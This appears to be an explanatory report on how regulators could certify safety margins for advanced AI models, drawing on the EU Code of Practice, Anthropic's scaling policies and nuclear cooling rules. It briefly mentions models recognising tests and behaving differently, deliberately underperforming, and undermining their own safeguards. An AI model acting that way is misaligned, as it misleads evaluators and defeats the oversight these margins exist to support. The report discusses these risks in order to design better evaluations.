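# Certifying AI safety margins when the evaluation methods are contested

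## What a certified safety margin claims

In safety certification, a regulator, or a body that acts for one, confirms that a product or system meets a safety requirement. Reactors, pesticides and cars all go through forms of it. The regulator can rarely observe safety directly, so it needs a rule for basing its decision on the result of a test or calculation. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the same approach for advanced AI models. Developers would have to show that certain risks stay below thresholds set by a regulator, with 1 in 100,000 as an illustrative threshold for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons. But experts still dispute whether tests of AI models measure the right thing and how wrong their results may be.

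### From a test result to a decision

The International Organization of Legal Metrology, an intergovernmental body for measurement rules, publishes *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a general account of how to decide whether something meets a requirement. It divides the decision into measuring the property, comparing the result with the requirement, and deciding what to do. A decision rule, written beforehand, specifies how the comparison accounts for measurement uncertainty.

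To obtain a safety certificate, an applicant tests the system with an approved method, a test or calculation procedure that the regulator has agreed in advance to accept as evidence. The applicant adds an uncertainty allowance to the result to cover possible error, and the regulator compares the total with the acceptance criterion, the limit that a result must meet. Some regimes subtract the allowance from the limit instead. The safety margin is the distance between the estimated risk or capability and the level at which experts expect harm. It depends on both the allowance and where the regulator sets the limit.

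A regulator who certifies a margin therefore vouches both for a comparison of two numbers, which anyone can check, and for the allowance being large enough to cover the method's actual errors. Judging the allowance is harder and requires validation, which means checking the method against independent evidence to learn how far people can trust its results, and for what. OIML's guide applies only when the item has a single measurable property with an essentially unique true value, and the people measuring it have already corrected for every significant systematic error they know of. A grocery scale meets these conditions, but it is doubtful that an AI model does.

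### An invented example

Suppose experts expect real harm once a model can complete some dangerous task about 20% of the time, and a regulator sets the limit at 10%. The approved method runs 200 independent trials. The model passes if the one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate, multiplied by a fixed factor of 1.5, is no higher than 10%.

A model succeeds in 6 of the 200 trials, an observed rate of 3%. The upper bound is the true rate at which 6 or fewer successes would occur only 5% of the time, and an exact binomial calculation puts it just under 6%. Multiplying that bound by 1.5 gives just under 9%, so the model passes.

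A second team then tests the same model with better tools, longer runs and more careful prompts. This effort to bring out all that a model can do during a test is called elicitation. The model now succeeds in 18 of 200 trials. The observed rate, 9%, is still below the limit, but the upper bound is about 13%, so the model fails even without the factor of 1.5. The original allowance covered sampling noise and left room for better elicitation to raise the success rate by a factor of about 1.7, but the second team tripled the rate.

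### Noise, bias and validity

Sampling noise is the small, random variation in the count when the same 200 trials are repeated on the same model. Bias pushes results in one direction, as weak elicitation did in the example. Validity is whether a test measures what people use it to make claims about, and even a consistent, unbiased score can lack it.

Statistics handles sampling noise well, but a tight bound can require many trials. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, calculates the number needed when the true rate is 5%. About 312 trials bring the expected one-sided 95% upper bound down to 7.5%, 1,564 bring it to 6%, and 21,716 bring it to 5.25%. The choice of formula matters too. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small AI test sets and found that the usual error bars, which rest on a normal approximation, contain the true rate less often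 than they should. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained it 92.5% of the time, and when a model fails every question the interval has zero width. The exact bound in the example avoids this defect. Bowyer and colleagues find it somewhat too wide, but for a safety limit that is better than too narrow. It still assumes independent trials. Ten variants each of twenty tasks make 200 trials, but a model that can do one variant can probably do the others, so they carry less information than 200 unrelated tasks.

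More trials do not reduce bias. If the first team in the example had run 2,000 trials with its weak set-up and counted 60 successes, the upper bound would have dropped to about 3.7%. The certificate would have looked more secure, but its bound would have been further from the 9% found with better elicitation.

Shifts of this size occur. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% with the benchmark's official software and 38.3% once it could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of long histories. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, found a similar effect in a later model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored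 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 98.6% with software that uses OpenAI's own memory features. In both cases, multiplying the lower score by 1.5 gives less than the higher score. Evaluation awareness can also bias results, because a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. *Affirmative safety* cited evidence in 2024 that models sometimes recognise test environments.

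Standard test theory is little help here because it assumes that errors are random and independent, and so average out. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) collects evidence that AI models violate this assumption, for example by failing when someone rephrases a question or changes its formatting. One response is to read every result as a lower bound on what a model can do and to keep conservative margins, as *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends. Conservative margins use assumptions that err towards overstating the risk, which is sound advice for a cautious decision-maker. But a lower bound on capability cannot show that capability is under a limit, so a certificate's claim would depend entirely on the allowance.

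Lack of validity is worse, because no allowance can correct for it. If the dangerous task in the example were a textbook exercise with little bearing on a real attack, the regulator could learn little about harm from either 3% or 13%. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, warns that where validity is low, a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) adds that losses compound across the stages of a test. In its illustration, a test that loses 30% of valid signal when people write the tasks, 20% when software simulates the setting and 25% when raters judge the outcome retains about 42% of it (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). These percentages are only illustrative, and a regulator could not read such figures off a test report and convert them into an allowance.

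### When nothing goes wrong

Applicants will often want to present a test with no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p ≈ 3/n. No failures in n trials therefore supports, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 3/n, which is 1.5% for 200 trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators use the same rule to set an upper limit on the risk of side effects that no trial participant suffered.

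On these terms, an applicant would need around 300,000 independent trials without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. Even then, the rate would apply only to the kind of trial the applicant ran, whereas the thresholds in *Affirmative safety* concern events in the world that no one can sample, such as a major security risk from AI-enabled weapons.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a medical methods paper, tells reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. The same question about thoroughness applies to eliciting an AI model's capabilities. Two hundred failed attempts at a dangerous task under a weak elicitation set-up satisfy the formula but don't show what the model would do under a strong one.

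### Whom the allowance protects

An allowance can favour the public by requiring a result to clear the limit by a margin, or favour the applicant by letting a result exceed the limit by up to that margin. OIML's guide calls these guarded acceptance and guarded rejection. Guarded acceptance commonly tightens the limit by twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement, which keeps the chance of wrongly passing an item at or below 2.3% if errors follow a normal distribution. The guide's example of guarded rejection is a speed trap. With a limit of 100 km/h and a relative radar uncertainty of 2%, police who want to be 99.9% sure of an offence should write tickets only for readings from about 107 km/h. With no allowance, an item that measures right at the limit has roughly an even chance of being on the wrong side of it.

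The direction of an allowance can matter more than its size. In the invented example, the factor of 1.5 favours the public, so an upper bound can be no higher than 6.7%. If the same factor were applied in the opposite direction, an upper bound of up to 15% would be acceptable, and the model would pass on the second team's result of 13%. Measurement cannot settle which direction is right. OIML treats the placing of limits as a policy decision that depends on the consequences of error, and wrongly fining a driver for speeding has different consequences from wrongly releasing a dangerous model.

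### Fixed and argued allowances

A fixed allowance is one that a rule sets in advance, like the factor of 1.5. An argued allowance is one that the applicant justifies case by case, often within a safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

With a fixed allowance, an applicant knows before testing what result it needs, and a regulator can compare one applicant with another. Fixed allowances are also hard to negotiate down, which matters a lot when the applicant knows the system far better than the regulator does. The case for them is arguably stronger when evaluation methods are disputed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) concedes that there is always some further way to improve a model's performance, so elicitation has no clear stopping point. Without a rule, argument over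 whether an applicant has done enough could go on indefinitely.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a choice of this kind when it capped each attempt on a suite of short hacking tasks at 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. AISI accepts that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it so that results stay measurable and comparable across models.

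The same suite supplies the best evidence against fixed allowances. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For the most capable models, raising only the token budget, from 2.5 million to 50 million, raises the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones did, so an allowance that fitted one generation of models can be too small for the next. One factor would not suit every test either. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found large gains from bigger budgets in cybersecurity and mathematics, but AISI reports that on a set of medical questions every model levelled off within its usual budget. A fixed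 factor can account for such differences only if someone has already measured them, so it cannot account for an unknown bias.

An argued allowance can reflect this evidence as it arrives, but it needs a regulator with the skill to contest the argument, and it gives the applicant a reason to argue for a small allowance. Under either arrangement, the certificate has to specify the test set-up because, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) points out, a capability claim that omits the elicitation method is only a claim about a test configuration.

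### Eight cases

AI developers and their evaluators now face this choice, as regulators in other fields have for decades. The European Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes first because its signatories already have to provide for a safety margin. Four older regimes follow. Reactor regulators have used both kinds of allowance. They first prescribed a deliberately pessimistic calculation for emergency cooling, and later let applicants justify their own estimate of the uncertainty instead. The hundredfold safety factor for chemicals is a fixed allowance that is still in use after long dispute about its basis. Banks calculate their risks with their own models, which supervisors approve, so the party being tested supplies the method. Car emissions rules had to deal with vehicles that emitted less in the laboratory than on the road, and their allowance favours the manufacturer.

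The remaining cases come from AI. The dispute over the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol concerns a single capability measurement and shows in detail what experts disagree about. A proposed statistical certificate for automated braking shows how much can be established mathematically from trials when everyone agrees on what a failure is. In the safety case for safeguards against misuse, by contrast, the developers had to argue for the allowance because no rule specified it.

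## The safety margin in the European Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose AI models and adds duties for the most advanced ones, which it classes as models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* offers one way to meet those duties. The chapter, which independent experts drafted over nine months, is part of a voluntary Code of Practice that the Commission published in July 2025. A company that signs the chapter promises, among other things, to leave a safety margin when it decides whether a model's risks are acceptable.

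### Who has to comply

A risk counts as systemic if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the businesses and products that use the model. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

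Providers do not have to sign the Code, but they must still meet their duties under the Act. They can demonstrate compliance by other appropriate methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Even so, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, regards the chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, and thinks it may shape expectations elsewhere.

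### How Measure 4.1 works

Signatories run a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. They identify the systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable. If not, they add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Every signatory has to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. Measure 4.1 of the Code governs the decision on acceptability.

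The signatory first defines tiers for each risk, mainly by what a model can do. One tier might start when a model can significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a biological weapon. Tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them, so that there is always a tier from which to measure a margin. A signatory may use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four risks on the compulsory list.

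Next, the signatory explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why this is enough. It also outlines the safeguards it would need at each tier. The signatory therefore writes its own acceptance criterion, which the regulator does in most certification regimes.

The signatory then applies the criterion with a safety margin, which must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and take account of limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, in the assessment, and in the effectiveness of safeguards. Most of this is an allowance for uncertainty, but the margin must also cover changes after the test. If the risks are unacceptable, or look likely to become so soon, the signatory must act before proceeding, for instance by restricting the model's release or withdrawing it.

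### What the margin has to cover

A model's capabilities can grow after a test through further training, new tools or more computing power at the time of use, and under the Code each of these can oblige a company to reassess. The gains can be large, as AISI found when it raised only the token budget on its hacking tasks. To cover this growth, a company has to forecast it, because the new tools and extra training do not yet exist at the time of the test.

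The assessment can also be wrong from the start. The Code's two examples are weak elicitation and "historical accuracy of similar assessments", and the second amounts to a form of validation. A company could compare its earlier estimates with what users and outside testers later got the same models to do, and base its allowance on the size of its past errors. That would give the margin an empirical basis only if errors stay about the same size from one generation of models to the next, and AISI's results on token budgets suggest they may not.

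Safeguards can fail too, since users may find a way around a filter, someone may switch it off, or the model itself may undermine it. Past failure rates are a poor guide because attackers adapt to safeguards. Signatories have to test safeguards under attack, and more thoroughly the more their decision depends on them.

The Code has no rule for combining these uncertainties, and the size of the margin depends heavily on the method a company chooses. Suppose a company thinks that weak elicitation may understate a model's success rate on a dangerous task by a factor of 2, and that later improvements and failing safeguards may each add a further factor of 1.5. If all three problems occur together, the factors multiply to 4.5. If the company expects only the largest problem to occur, it needs a factor of 2. If it treats the three as independent random errors, it can take the square root of the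 sum of their squared logarithms and convert the result back to a factor, which is about 2.5. With a limit of 10%, the highest passing result would be about 2.2%, 5% or 4% respectively. The assumption of independent random errors is doubtful, since all three problems push the true risk upwards, but a company could describe any of these margins as appropriate.

Signatories may express a risk as a probability distribution, as a range of probabilities and damages, or as a word such as "moderate". A word can't be multiplied by a safety factor, so a margin on "moderate" can hardly mean more than treating the risk as one level higher. The protection this gives depends on where the company set the boundaries between levels.

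The Code calls for an "appropriate" safety margin but sets neither its size nor a method for calculating it. Elsewhere it gives numbers. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, calls for encryption with at least 256-bit security, and defines one class of attacker as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something newer. It defines best practice as whatever providers of these models accept as best at the time. Signatories also recognise the precautionary principle, which favours wide margins where evidence is poor. But until the AI Office, the part of the Commission that receives their reports, issues guidance, the companies largely set the standard for one another.

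### What counts as a good test

Signatories also choose their own tests. The Code's examples include question sets, benchmarks, attempts to make a model misbehave, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task, but none of these guarantees acceptance. Appendix 3 describes qualities that any evaluation in the full assessment must have.

Internal validity means results are as accurate as scientifically possible within the test setting. A signatory can demonstrate it with large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, and checks that the test material was not in the training data. External validity means results can be used as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means other people get consistent results using the same data, code and conditions.

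Some of these are much easier to quantify than others. A company can calculate its sampling error. For external validity, it may document the test environment, including how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. A reader then knows where the result could be misleading but not by how much, and the size of the margin depends on how much. Reproducibility helps even less with bias, because two teams that use the same weak set-up will get the same low result.

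The rules on elicitation are more definite. Signatories have to use state-of-the-art techniques to avoid underestimating a model and to limit the risk that it deliberately underperforms, as it might if it recognises a test. At a minimum, they have to match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and the tools and software that customers are likely to use with it. This gives companies a stopping point for elicitation that they would otherwise lack, but they still have to judge how skilled and well funded the likely misusers are. The figures of ten professionals and €1 million concern the protection of models against intruders, and Appendix 3 gives no equivalent figures for testing.

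Signatories must also use outside evaluators who are financially and operationally independent of the company. A signatory is exempt if its model qualifies as similarly safe to an older one, or if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, it must count the missing outside tests as additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. This is a clear reason for a wider margin, but again the Code does not specify how much wider.

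### Comparison with an older model

A provider can avoid much of this work by showing that a new model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Under Appendix 2 of the Code, the reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or have been on the market before the Commission published the chapter. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must not create a materially different way of causing harm. On lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, it must score no higher than the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error", although the provider may disregard small gains that do not materially raise the risk. The provider must again leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin", here to allow for measurement error and missing information.

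If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not need outside evaluators for that risk and does not have to give outsiders free access for testing after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report.

If a weak set-up understates the capabilities of a new model and its predecessor by the same amount, the error cancels when the two are compared, and the company needs an allowance only for whatever differs between them. But the errors may not be equal. If the newer model gains more from a large token budget, it can match its predecessor on a benchmark run with a small budget and still be much more capable when a determined user gives it a large one.

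Noise is also harder to make negligible than the wording suggests. Suppose each model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly, with a separate random set of questions for each. The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 4.9 percentage points. At one-sided 95% confidence, the new model could be about 8 points better than the old one. Reducing that margin to 1 point would take about 13,000 questions per model. Giving both models the same questions would lower that number, by an amount that depends on how often they get the same ones right.

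Another problem is that a model can serve as the reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment, if it was on the market before the chapter appeared. The new model's claim to safety then rests on the old model's record and on a lack of evidence against it. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

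### What the AI Office receives

Signatories report their margins to the AI Office in a Model Report. Under Measure 7.2 of the Code, they must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, "including details of the safety margins incorporated", and list foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. The second requirement may prove more useful, because it makes companies state their assumptions before anyone has tested them. For example, a company might write that its margin assumes no new tool will raise the model's success rate by more than half. If such a tool appeared, the company would have to update its report. Companies must also update their reports if evaluation methods improve materially.

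The report includes evaluation results, a description of the elicitation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Five are enough to expose a badly broken test, but they can miss even common faults. If none of the five shows a fault, up to 45% of all runs could still be faulty at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

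The arrangement falls short of certification because the company decides whether to go ahead. It has to give the AI Office the report by the time the model reaches the market, but the Code does not make it wait for approval. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim version with the details of the margin without delay. A dispute over the margin may therefore begin when the model is already in use. Outsiders will often see less, since companies publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and these need only describe the results at a high level.

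The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement starts on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Enforcement can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. Access to models is the most important of these for the safety margin, because the AI Office could then run stronger tests than the company did and see whether the company's allowance covers the difference.

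In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs urged the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff and to recruit technical experts as actively as the UK's AISI does. They also asked for regular reviews of the chapter, for example every two years, and for continuing guidance on how to comply. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter in line with any AI Office guidance, so the Office could recommend a minimum margin or a standard test without waiting for a new Code.

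### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Anthropic (2023) tried a fixed safety margin nearly two years before the Code appeared. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause training if a model approached a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. It used effective compute to measure how close a model was to that level. Effective compute is roughly the computing power needed to train an equally capable model without improvements in technique. Anthropic committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. It aimed for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous.

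The two numbers were meant to work together. If the warning level is C, the dangerous level is 6C. In the worst case, a model passes one test just below C and takes the next just below 4C. The second test gives a warning while the model is still below the dangerous level by a factor of at least 6/4, or 1.5. Anthropic wanted this remaining margin so that training could continue safely while it ran the evaluations.

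The calculation depends on the buffer being sixfold. To establish that, a company has to know how a dangerous capability grows with compute and at what level it becomes dangerous, for models that nobody has trained yet. Anthropic conceded in the same policy that nobody could put a true upper bound on a model's capabilities.

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had not explicitly designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. Its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but it was assessing its own work with the same methods that could not establish the buffer.

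### From a number to an argument

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) dropped the buffer. The company said the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently exactly how large a buffer it needed. It also gave up the idea of having its board approve tests in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often. Instead, Anthropic would make a case that a model was far enough below each threshold, supported by informal forecasts of how much more capable the model might become with further training and better elicitation.

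Anthropic had to make the case for this allowance. If it could not, it would treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold and apply stronger safeguards. But Anthropic's own chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decided whether the case was good enough.

Anthropic kept the fourfold compute trigger for full testing but lengthened the time interval from three months to six. A rough calculation suggests that the old sixfold buffer would not have covered the change. The company informally estimated that improvements made after training were equivalent to tripling effective compute each year, which is a factor of about 1.3 over three months and 1.7 over six. If those gains come on top of an almost fourfold increase from training, a model could advance by a factor of about 5.3 between full tests on the old schedule, which is within the buffer, and 6.9 on the new one, which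 exceeds it. Anthropic had a reasonable motive, since testing every three months had left its teams too little time for thorough tests and better methods. But without a stated buffer, outsiders had no figure to check the longer interval against.

In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research. But it said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

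Version 3.0 of the policy, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect later that month. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the April version with what the company calls minor changes, contains no compute buffer. Anthropic explains that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" for safety at each threshold, and commits to publishing a report on its own risks every three to six months. In May it revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, in the eighth version of the policy in under three years. A company that writes its own acceptance criterion can change both the limit and the allowance. The Code also permits such changes, but signatories have to record and explain them.

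### Risks that other companies create

Anthropic has also changed its position on its competitors. In 2023 it said that a catastrophic risk from other companies' language models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. A year later it said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then add little to the risk.

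In such cases, the 2026 policy lets Anthropic base part of its justification for going ahead on a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems unavoidably pose. If this argument plays a major role, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the risk report. The company also promises to acknowledge when it considers a model's risks significant in absolute terms. It reasons that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

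Measure 4.1 of the Code requires a signatory to determine whether the risks stemming from its own model are acceptable, whatever its competitors do. This matters for the margin because a company that measures its risk against its competitors' can accept more risk as they become less careful. The Code does allow a comparison with other models for security, where a provider is exempt from the commitments if its model is less capable than one that anybody can download. Anthropic describes its policy as voluntary and deals with stricter regulatory requirements in separate documents, so the policy does not establish how the company would defend a margin to the AI Office.

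### Open or uniform methods

The Code's signatories accept that finding the most effective methods "remains an evolving challenge", and that the Code should encourage providers to improve on existing ones. If a provider achieves equal or better safety more efficiently, its approach should be eligible for consideration for wider adoption. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, and notes that most AI risk management standards date from before general-purpose models. Anthropic's experience supports leaving the size of the margin unspecified. The company chose a buffer, could not establish that its tests provided it, and withdrew it after about thirteen months. If a regulator had made the same buffer compulsory, every developer would have had to comply with a figure that nobody had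 validated.

However, uniform methods, like fixed allowances, make companies easier to compare. Anthropic acknowledges that when safety rests on arguments, developers may differ greatly on what counts as good risk assessment. It would prefer third parties to decide which arguments are adequate, and it wants countries to harmonise their standards of evidence to avoid a race to the bottom. The Code allows this divergence. Two signatories with identical test results could combine the same uncertainties into factors of 2 and 4.5, and the AI Office would have to work through both reports to learn why.

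Ziosi and colleagues distinguish problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus from failures to carry out what people already agree on. Scientists do not yet agree on how large an elicitation allowance should be, so no rule can settle it. But even without that consensus, companies can state the allowance they made for each uncertainty, how they combined the allowances, and how far off their past estimates were. The AI Office could require all signatories to report this in the same format long before it could justify a single number for the allowance. That format could build on a template for developers' safety frameworks published by METR, a non-profit AI safety organisation. The template draws mainly on the Code and includes a section on deciding whether risks are acceptable.

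## Nuclear reactors and the emergency cooling rule

The European Code leaves the method, the limit and the allowance largely to the company. US reactor regulators did nearly the opposite in the 1970s. They prescribed the emergency cooling calculation in detail, including individual equations, while experts inside and outside the government still disputed whether anyone could calculate the accident reliably.

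### An accident that nobody could stage

In most power reactors, water under high pressure carries heat away from the fuel. If a large pipe breaks, the pressure collapses and much of the water escapes as steam. Engineers call this a loss-of-coolant accident. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first several per cent of the reactor's full power. The fuel sits in thin zirconium alloy tubes called cladding. Very hot cladding reacts with steam, which releases hydrogen and more heat and leaves the metal brittle. The emergency core cooling system has to get water to the fuel before the cladding fails.

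A regulator can't break the main pipe of a working reactor to test its emergency cooling. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which regulated US reactors until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) replaced it in 1975, relied instead on computer codes that simulated such a break. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho compared the codes with Semiscale, a small test rig with an electrically heated core. Steam rising through the vessel held back the emergency water, and most of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core, which the codes had not predicted.

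The AEC replied that the rig was too small and too unlike a real reactor for the result to apply to one. The objection was reasonable, but it left the AEC without an experiment of its own to show that the codes were right.

### Interim criteria and the hearings

In June 1971 the AEC issued interim criteria, which limited the calculated cladding temperature to 2,300°F and specified how to calculate it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group of critics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, challenged them. Idaho National Laboratory, in its history of the test site, describes the Semiscale tests as support for the interim criteria and records that the Union attacked both the tests and the criteria as not conservative enough. Both sides could use the same small experiment because nobody knew how to scale its results up to a full-size reactor.

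The AEC held public hearings in 1972 and 1973. The Union argued that nobody had checked the codes against a test of a complete cooling system with nuclear fuel. It also argued that overheated cladding could swell and block the channels the water had to flow through. The AEC's own laboratories were divided. Ford (2019), in *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety*, recalls the Union's surprise at how many people at Oak Ridge and the Idaho station held views close to its own and far from the official position.

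The AEC kept the computer codes but required pessimistic assumptions where the codes were weakest. It could have waited for better experiments, but plants were already running and others were waiting for licences.

### The limits and the prescribed calculation

The final rule appeared in January 1974. Its two best-known limits are still in section 50.46 (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*). The calculated cladding temperature must not exceed 2,200°F, 100 degrees below the interim limit, and oxidation must not consume more than 17% of the cladding's thickness at any point. The rule also caps hydrogen at 1% of the amount that would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted. The core must keep a shape that water can cool and must stay cool in the long term.

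At first, applicants had only one approved method for showing that they met these limits, an evaluation model built to the specification in eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*. An evaluation model is one or more computer codes together with all their assumptions and inputs. According to the NRC, the specification has about 40 required and acceptable features. It builds in the allowance by requiring the applicant to assume that the reactor has been running at 102% of its licensed power and to multiply the decay heat of the fission products by 1.2. Together, these raise that heat by about 22% (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). The applicant must also assume that the most damaging single failure has disabled part of the emergency equipment.

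Other features of the rule respond to the disputes of 1970–73. In the Semiscale tests, steam had carried the emergency water out of the break, so for pressurised-water reactors the applicant must subtract all the water injected while this bypassing lasts. The Union had raised concerns about the cladding swelling, so the model must not underestimate it. When water rises through the core at less than an inch per second, the applicant must assume that only steam cools the fuel, and must allow for any blockage that swelling causes.

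These assumptions did not require the experts to agree. One expert might think that a third of the water would bypass the core and another that nearly all of it would, but both could accept that the worst case was all of it. Where physics sets a worst case, a regulator can prescribe it without settling the real value. Decay heat has no such physical limit, so the AEC had to choose a number. It applied its factor of 1.2 to a draft standard from 1971, and the rule still refers to that draft.

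The NRC (1998) later attributed the large margins to cautious limits and cautious calculation rules. A plant with a calculated temperature of 2,199°F would pass, and its supporters could still say it had a wide margin, but nobody could tell how wide it was until someone ran larger experiments.

### What the large experiments found

The Loss-of-Fluid Test reactor (LOFT) in Idaho was a small working reactor built to test what happens when the cooling circuit breaks. It ran its first loss-of-coolant test with nuclear fuel in December 1978, almost five years after the rule appeared. In the early large-break tests, the cladding stayed far below 2,200°F, and water rewetted the hot fuel within seconds, earlier than the computer codes had predicted. Appendix K forbids applicants to count on this rewetting during the first phase of the accident, even if their own calculation appears to justify it.

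Researchers then argued over whether the thermocouples attached to the outside of the fuel rods had helped to cool them. If so, the test used to validate the codes would have overstated the margin.

In the 1980s, engineers in Germany tested the bypass problem in a full-size reactor vessel without nuclear fuel. Emergency water got past the steam more easily than it had in small rigs. The AEC had been right that Semiscale exaggerated the problem, although it could not have known by how much then.

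Calculations supported the same conclusion. In one comparison, a best-judgment calculation gave a maximum cladding temperature 980°F lower than the Appendix K calculation did for the same peak power density. This figure is weaker evidence than LOFT's because it comes from comparing two calculations, and nobody attached a statistical confidence level to it.

The Three Mile Island accident of March 1979 exposed a different weakness. A relief valve stuck open, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. The approved calculation allowed for equipment failure but not for operators turning down working equipment. A wide margin for a broken pipe gave little protection against that mistake, and a larger factor on decay heat would not have helped.

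### Realistic calculations from 1988

By the 1980s, experiments had shown that the prescribed calculation was too pessimistic, but plants still had to limit their power to satisfy it. In September 1988 the NRC amended the rule so that an applicant could instead model the accident realistically. An applicant that does so must compare its model with experimental data, identify the uncertainties in the method and its inputs, and show "a high level of probability" that the result stays within the limits. It therefore has to justify its allowance for uncertainty instead of using a fixed one. The limits themselves, including the 2,200°F limit, did not change, according to the NRC's guide to the amendment.

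Some of the NRC's questions to the public, reprinted in the Federal Register, show how unsure it was. It asked whether to phase out the old method after a time. Commissioner Asselstine asked whether to require an explicit degree of conservatism in the realistic models. He also pointed out that the change would allow a 5 to 10% increase in the radioactive material that a core meltdown could release. The approved calculation would be more accurate, but if plants used their newly measured margin to run at higher power, an accident outside the calculation's scope could do more harm.

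Appendix K remains available, and the rule gives no number for "a high level of probability". In practice the NRC has accepted 95%.

### Why 59 runs

Realistic calculations have dozens of uncertain inputs, such as the decay heat, the gap between fuel and cladding, and the rate at which water escapes. One way to combine them is to draw a value for each input at random from its range, run the code, record the highest cladding temperature, and repeat with new draws. The analyst then has to decide how many runs are enough.

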